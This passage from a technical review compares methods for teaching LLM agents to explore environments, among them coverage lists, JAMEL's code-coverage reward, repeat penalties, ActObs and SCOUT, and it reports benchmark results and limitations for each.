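A partial summary can also mislead even when it is accurate. Ten steps of exploring the shared drive would probably turn up "march_payments" and miss the text file about Lisbon. The agent would read in the summary that the company keeps its payments in that spreadsheet, and would have less reason to look further than if it had read nothing.

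Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many real environments are too large to explore in advance, and suggest that agents should learn to explore with the task in mind. They also prompt the agent to try different actions and see what happens, which is harmless in a simulated kitchen but might delete a file or send an email on a live system.

### Who writes the list?

The main objection to rewarding coverage is that somebody has to know what is worth finding. Nobody tells the agent what to look for during a run, but a program compares everything the agent does during training with a list of correct answers, so the supervision comes from the training instead of the prompt.

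For a text game, the list takes almost no work to make because the program that runs the game contains every object and rule. The shared drive has no such program. If the list included every file, the agent would earn as much reward for opening the marketing photographs as for opening the note about Lisbon. A shorter list would need someone to decide which files matter, and anyone who knew that the Lisbon ledger mattered could tell the agent directly. Ye and colleagues face the same choice on a small scale, since their method filters the list for relevance.

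However, the agent needs the list only during training. If the habit of exploring carries over, developers can train agents in games that come with lists and use them in offices that don't. The objection therefore depends on whether the habit transfers to new kinds of environment, and Ye and colleagues provide little evidence on this. They trained and tested in the same three kinds of environment, and even the altered households are still part of ALFWorld.

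Three other methods don't need a list. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, June 2026) describes JAMEL, which rewards actions that run new parts of a program's code. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, September 2026) introduces ActObs, which trains the model to predict how the environment will respond. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) presents SCOUT, which uses tiny networks to explore for the model.

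| Method | What replaces the list | Training environments | Test beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMEL | Whether an action runs code that has not run before | 86 web apps | 10 other web apps |
| ActObs | The environment's own response to each action | Command-line tasks | Code editing in six languages |
| SCOUT | Each puzzle's ordinary task reward, earned by a small network | Six kinds of puzzle | Harder scrambles of one puzzle |

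### New code as a sign of discovery

A browser can record which parts of a web app's code have run. JAMEL adds up the lines, branches, statements and functions that have run at least once. An action that raises the total gets a reward of 1, and any other action gets 0. The record survives when the browser returns to the start page, so the agent can't get rewarded again for running the same code. As it runs out of new code that is easy to reach, it has to go deeper into the app to get more rewards.

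Tian and colleagues trained their agent by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, despite the talk of rewards. A general-purpose language model explored 86 apps, and they cut each episode off after its last discovery. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the remaining steps, about 24,000 in total. A second, smaller model compresses each past step into a single vector, which gives the agent a compact record of everything it has tried.

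JAMEL's exploration transfers to new apps. On ten apps that it had not seen, it made a discovery on an average of 20.7 of its 50 steps, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two open models of similar size built for operating apps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with its full history in the prompt, averaged 19.9 from text alone and 20.9 with screenshots, but it read about 18 to 22 times as many tokens as JAMEL. JAMEL got stuck in some apps, such as the shopping app Pinduoduo, where it kept trying to click things behind a pop-up window.

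It is less clear why JAMEL did so much better than the other open models. Tian and colleagues think those models stalled because they discard parts of their history. Training may also explain the gap, since the other models were trained to complete tasks, while JAMEL was trained on exactly what the test measures. Training JAMEL without its memory, or on the same episodes without the cut, would have shown how much each part contributed. Tian and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the exploration helps with a later task.

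Rewarding an agent for running new code works well for finding out what an app can do, but poorly for finding out what its documents contain. Opening one text file on the shared drive runs the same code as opening any other, so after the first file, the agent would get no reward for opening the note about Lisbon.

### Penalizing repeats

A simpler reward can also take account of the content an agent sees. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary task reward but subtracted a fortieth of the reward for success each time the agent saw exactly the same text again in a run. The agent would be penalized for a third failed attempt to cool the mug, but not for reading a new file.

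Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld with and without the penalty and kept everything else the same. In familiar scenes, 37.0% of steps returned a repeated observation with the penalty, compared with 59.3% without it. In unseen scenes, the agent found the object it needed in 85.9% of runs with the penalty and 64.8% without it. After longer training, the agent with the penalty succeeded in 94.5% of runs in unseen scenes, compared with 82.8% for an agent trained with a strong existing method, and 11.5% of its steps were repetitive, compared with 45.3%. As in the work by Ye and colleagues, though, the unseen scenes are still households with the same commands. They also caution that larger models may have fewer of these problems.

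The penalty would discourage agents from repeating an old probe to check whether a rule has changed, which is a useful habit. If nothing has changed, the agent sees the same result and is penalized for checking.

Signals like these can also reward an agent for seeing variety that carries no useful information. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the "noisy TV problem" from earlier research, in which an agent rewarded for seeing things it failed to predict may keep watching random static because its predictions never improve. A common fix is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error.

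Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that several well-known rewards have a problem of this kind. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once at an unknown time or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, or it can keep the display on and watch random digits and colors, which follow a rule it already knows. Inspecting is more informative, since the agent could generate random digits itself. But if the reward is higher for rarely seen observations, then over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes it skips the inspection. Rewards for surprising observations have the same result.

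The proof concerns agents that maximize such a reward perfectly and have no task, so it doesn't predict what a trained language model will do. But it shows where the repeat penalty could fail. ALFWorld describes the same situation in the same words every time, but a website with a clock or changing advertisements shows slightly different text on each visit, so an agent could reload one page repeatedly without a penalty. Code coverage is safer in this respect, because a changing advertisement soon stops running new code.

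### Predicting what the environment will return

ActObs avoids the problem differently, by never rewarding the agent for what it chooses to look at. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train an agent to imitate recorded sessions by a stronger model. Each session alternates between commands and the computer's responses, and developers usually train the agent to predict only the commands. ActObs also trains it to predict the responses, which made up about 45% of the text in this case. Predicting a response requires some idea of what the command does, even though the agent will never have to write responses itself.

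Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 such sessions, then trained them further with ordinary GRPO and task reward on 2,392 command-line tasks. In the table, the first score for each test is the success rate on a single attempt, and the score for 16 attempts is the share of tasks solved at least once.

| Model | Trained to predict | Terminal-Bench 2.0, one attempt | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 16 attempts | Code editing, one attempt |
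|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Commands | 5.6% | 18.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Commands and responses | 7.2% | 19.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Commands | 12.3% | 23.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Commands and responses | 11.0% | 27.0% | 14.2% |

The results on Terminal-Bench are mixed. After training, the larger model solved three more of the 89 tasks at least once, but it was less likely to solve a task on a single attempt. The published margins of error cover variation between attempts by the same trained model, and results from a second training run might differ by more than that. The code-editing results are more encouraging, because both models improved on those tasks even though neither stage of training included them.

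It is also uncertain whether the models improved because they had learned what commands do. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 8B model on responses taken from the wrong sessions, its success rate before reinforcement learning was 3.7% instead of 7.9%. But training on unrelated computer logs left the rate at 7.9%, so the results show that wrong responses do harm, not that right ones help. The benefit of ActObs appears only after reinforcement learning, and the published results do not include these two comparisons at that stage. There is some more direct evidence that models lose knowledge of what commands do under the usual practice of training only on commands, since this made the model worse at predicting responses than it had been before any training.

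"Exploration" here mostly means variety between attempts. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. The successful run tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes, a sequence that agents with less varied attempts never tried. Such variety is useful when a program can check which attempt worked, but it would be less useful to someone who gets only one answer, for example to a question about March payments.

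These experiments also complicate the case against task reward. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B agent trained only on commands responded to an error by repeating the same command 55.5% of the time. After training on task reward alone, this fell to 0.7%. Ye and colleagues measured repetition differently, but task reward evidently doesn't always produce an agent that keeps repeating a failed action. A large and varied set of tasks may be enough to prevent this repetition.

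### Small networks that explore first

Trial and error takes a lot of computation for a language model, because it runs billions of parameters for every word it writes, even if the only choice is whether to move left or right. SCOUT gives the trial and error to "scouts", neural networks with about 10,000 parameters that run on an ordinary processor. A scout plays one puzzle repeatedly and learns from the puzzle's reward. It then records 4,000 games, a program converts them into text, and the language model learns to imitate them. Finally, the language model practices the puzzle itself with reinforcement learning.

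The six puzzles include Sudoku on a 4×4 grid, the box-pushing game Sokoban and a small Rubik's Cube. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.18 out of a possible 1 without training, 0.38 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.86 with SCOUT. SCOUT also cut training for the hardest cube setting from 24.0 to 9.6 GPU hours.

Sudoku shows why imitation helps. The untrained model never solved a puzzle, and reinforcement learning alone raised its score to only 0.06 because it had almost no successes to learn from. Imitating the scout first raised the score to 0.29, which gave reinforcement learning enough successes to learn from and bring the score to 0.97. The scout didn't have to be very good, since the language model still reached 0.98 with one that had done a tenth of its training and solved 55% of the puzzles.

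Wang and colleagues point out that this 3-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.60. But Gemini wasn't trained on these puzzles, so we can't tell from this comparison which model is better at exploring something new.

SCOUT is the least convincing of the three methods as a way to teach exploration, because the language model learns what a scout found out and never has to find it out itself. The only test of transfer to a new difficulty used the cube. A model trained on cubes scrambled with three turns solved 58% of cubes scrambled with four and 45% with five. A different puzzle needs a new scout, a fast simulator, a short list of possible moves and a reward for success. To use SCOUT on the shared drive, a developer would need a copy that a tiny network could search thousands of times and a program that already contained the correct total for March.
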